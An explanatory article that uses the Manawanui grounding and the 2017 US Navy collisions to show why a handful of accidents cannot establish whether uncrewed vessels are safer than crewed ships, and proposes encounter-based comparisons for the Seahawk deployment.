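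The New Zealand survey ship Manawanui ran onto a reef off Samoa in October 2024, caught fire and sank. All 75 people aboard survived. The navy's Court of Inquiry found that the crew had not realised the ship was still on autopilot. When it did not respond when they tried to turn, they thought its thrusters had failed, and it kept heading towards land.

The Fitzgerald collision is the strongest evidence in favor of software. A large container ship produces a clear radar echo, the encounter was a standard crossing, and software monitors both sides continuously. Working collision-avoidance software would probably have turned the destroyer in time.

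In the other two accidents, however, the crew misunderstood what was controlling the ship. Manawanui's autopilot was operating as set. There are more chances for this mistake when an uncrewed vessel switches between software, a shore operator and an operator on a nearby ship. Removing all supervisors would prevent the confusion, but then nobody could correct a bad chart or a wrong heading.

The crews also mattered after the accidents. Fitzgerald's sailors spent hours controlling the flooding and brought the ship back to port, and Manawanui's crew got everybody off in the dark. An uncrewed vessel has no sailors who could drown in flooded sleeping quarters after a collision, but it also has nobody to control damage or board the other ship to help.

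### Why these cases do not give an accident rate

Comparing the safety of crewed and uncrewed vessels requires a measure of exposure, such as miles sailed or ships encountered, and the same definition of an accident for both. Without these, two drone boat accidents that killed no one and two destroyer collisions that together killed seventeen people don't show that uncrewed vessels are safer.

The 2017 collisions of the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain are famous because people died. In the same year and region, the cruiser Antietam ran aground in Tokyo Bay and the cruiser Lake Champlain collided with a South Korean fishing boat. Counting all four accidents instead of the two famous ones doubles the accident rate for crewed ships. That year was also exceptionally bad, so using it to represent crewed ships would make uncrewed ships look better by comparison.

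A hypothetical navy with an average of 100 ships under way at 12 knots would sail about 10.5 million nautical miles a year. Two serious collisions in that year would mean one every 5.3 million miles. Uncrewed vessels would have to sail about 16 million miles without a serious collision to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. The 200,000 miles that Leidos claims for its vessels and software are just over 1% of that distance, too few to establish the comparison even if they were sailed without a serious collision.

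Accidents per mile is also a poor measure. A vessel might give way twice in 2,000 miles across the Pacific, then ten times in a 50-mile strait, which is 200 times as often per mile. Uncrewed vessels have probably done much of their sailing far offshore or on test ranges, while destroyers regularly enter crowded ports. Accidents per encounter would be a fairer measure, but it would still need to distinguish between meeting one tanker and meeting a fishing fleet at night.

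The rescue record is also too small to establish a success rate. The only known attempt succeeded, but a boat that succeeds only 5% of the time could also have succeeded on its first attempt. Other attempts may have failed and gone unreported, because navies have more reason to announce a rescue than a failure.

Seahawk and the crewed escorts in the Roosevelt group are sailing through much of the same water in the same weeks. If the Navy kept the same record of encounters for all of them, it could compare Seahawk's software with human crews in similar traffic, which would be fairer and wouldn't require waiting for accidents. It would also have to record every time a person took over from the software or an escort cleared traffic out of Seahawk's way.
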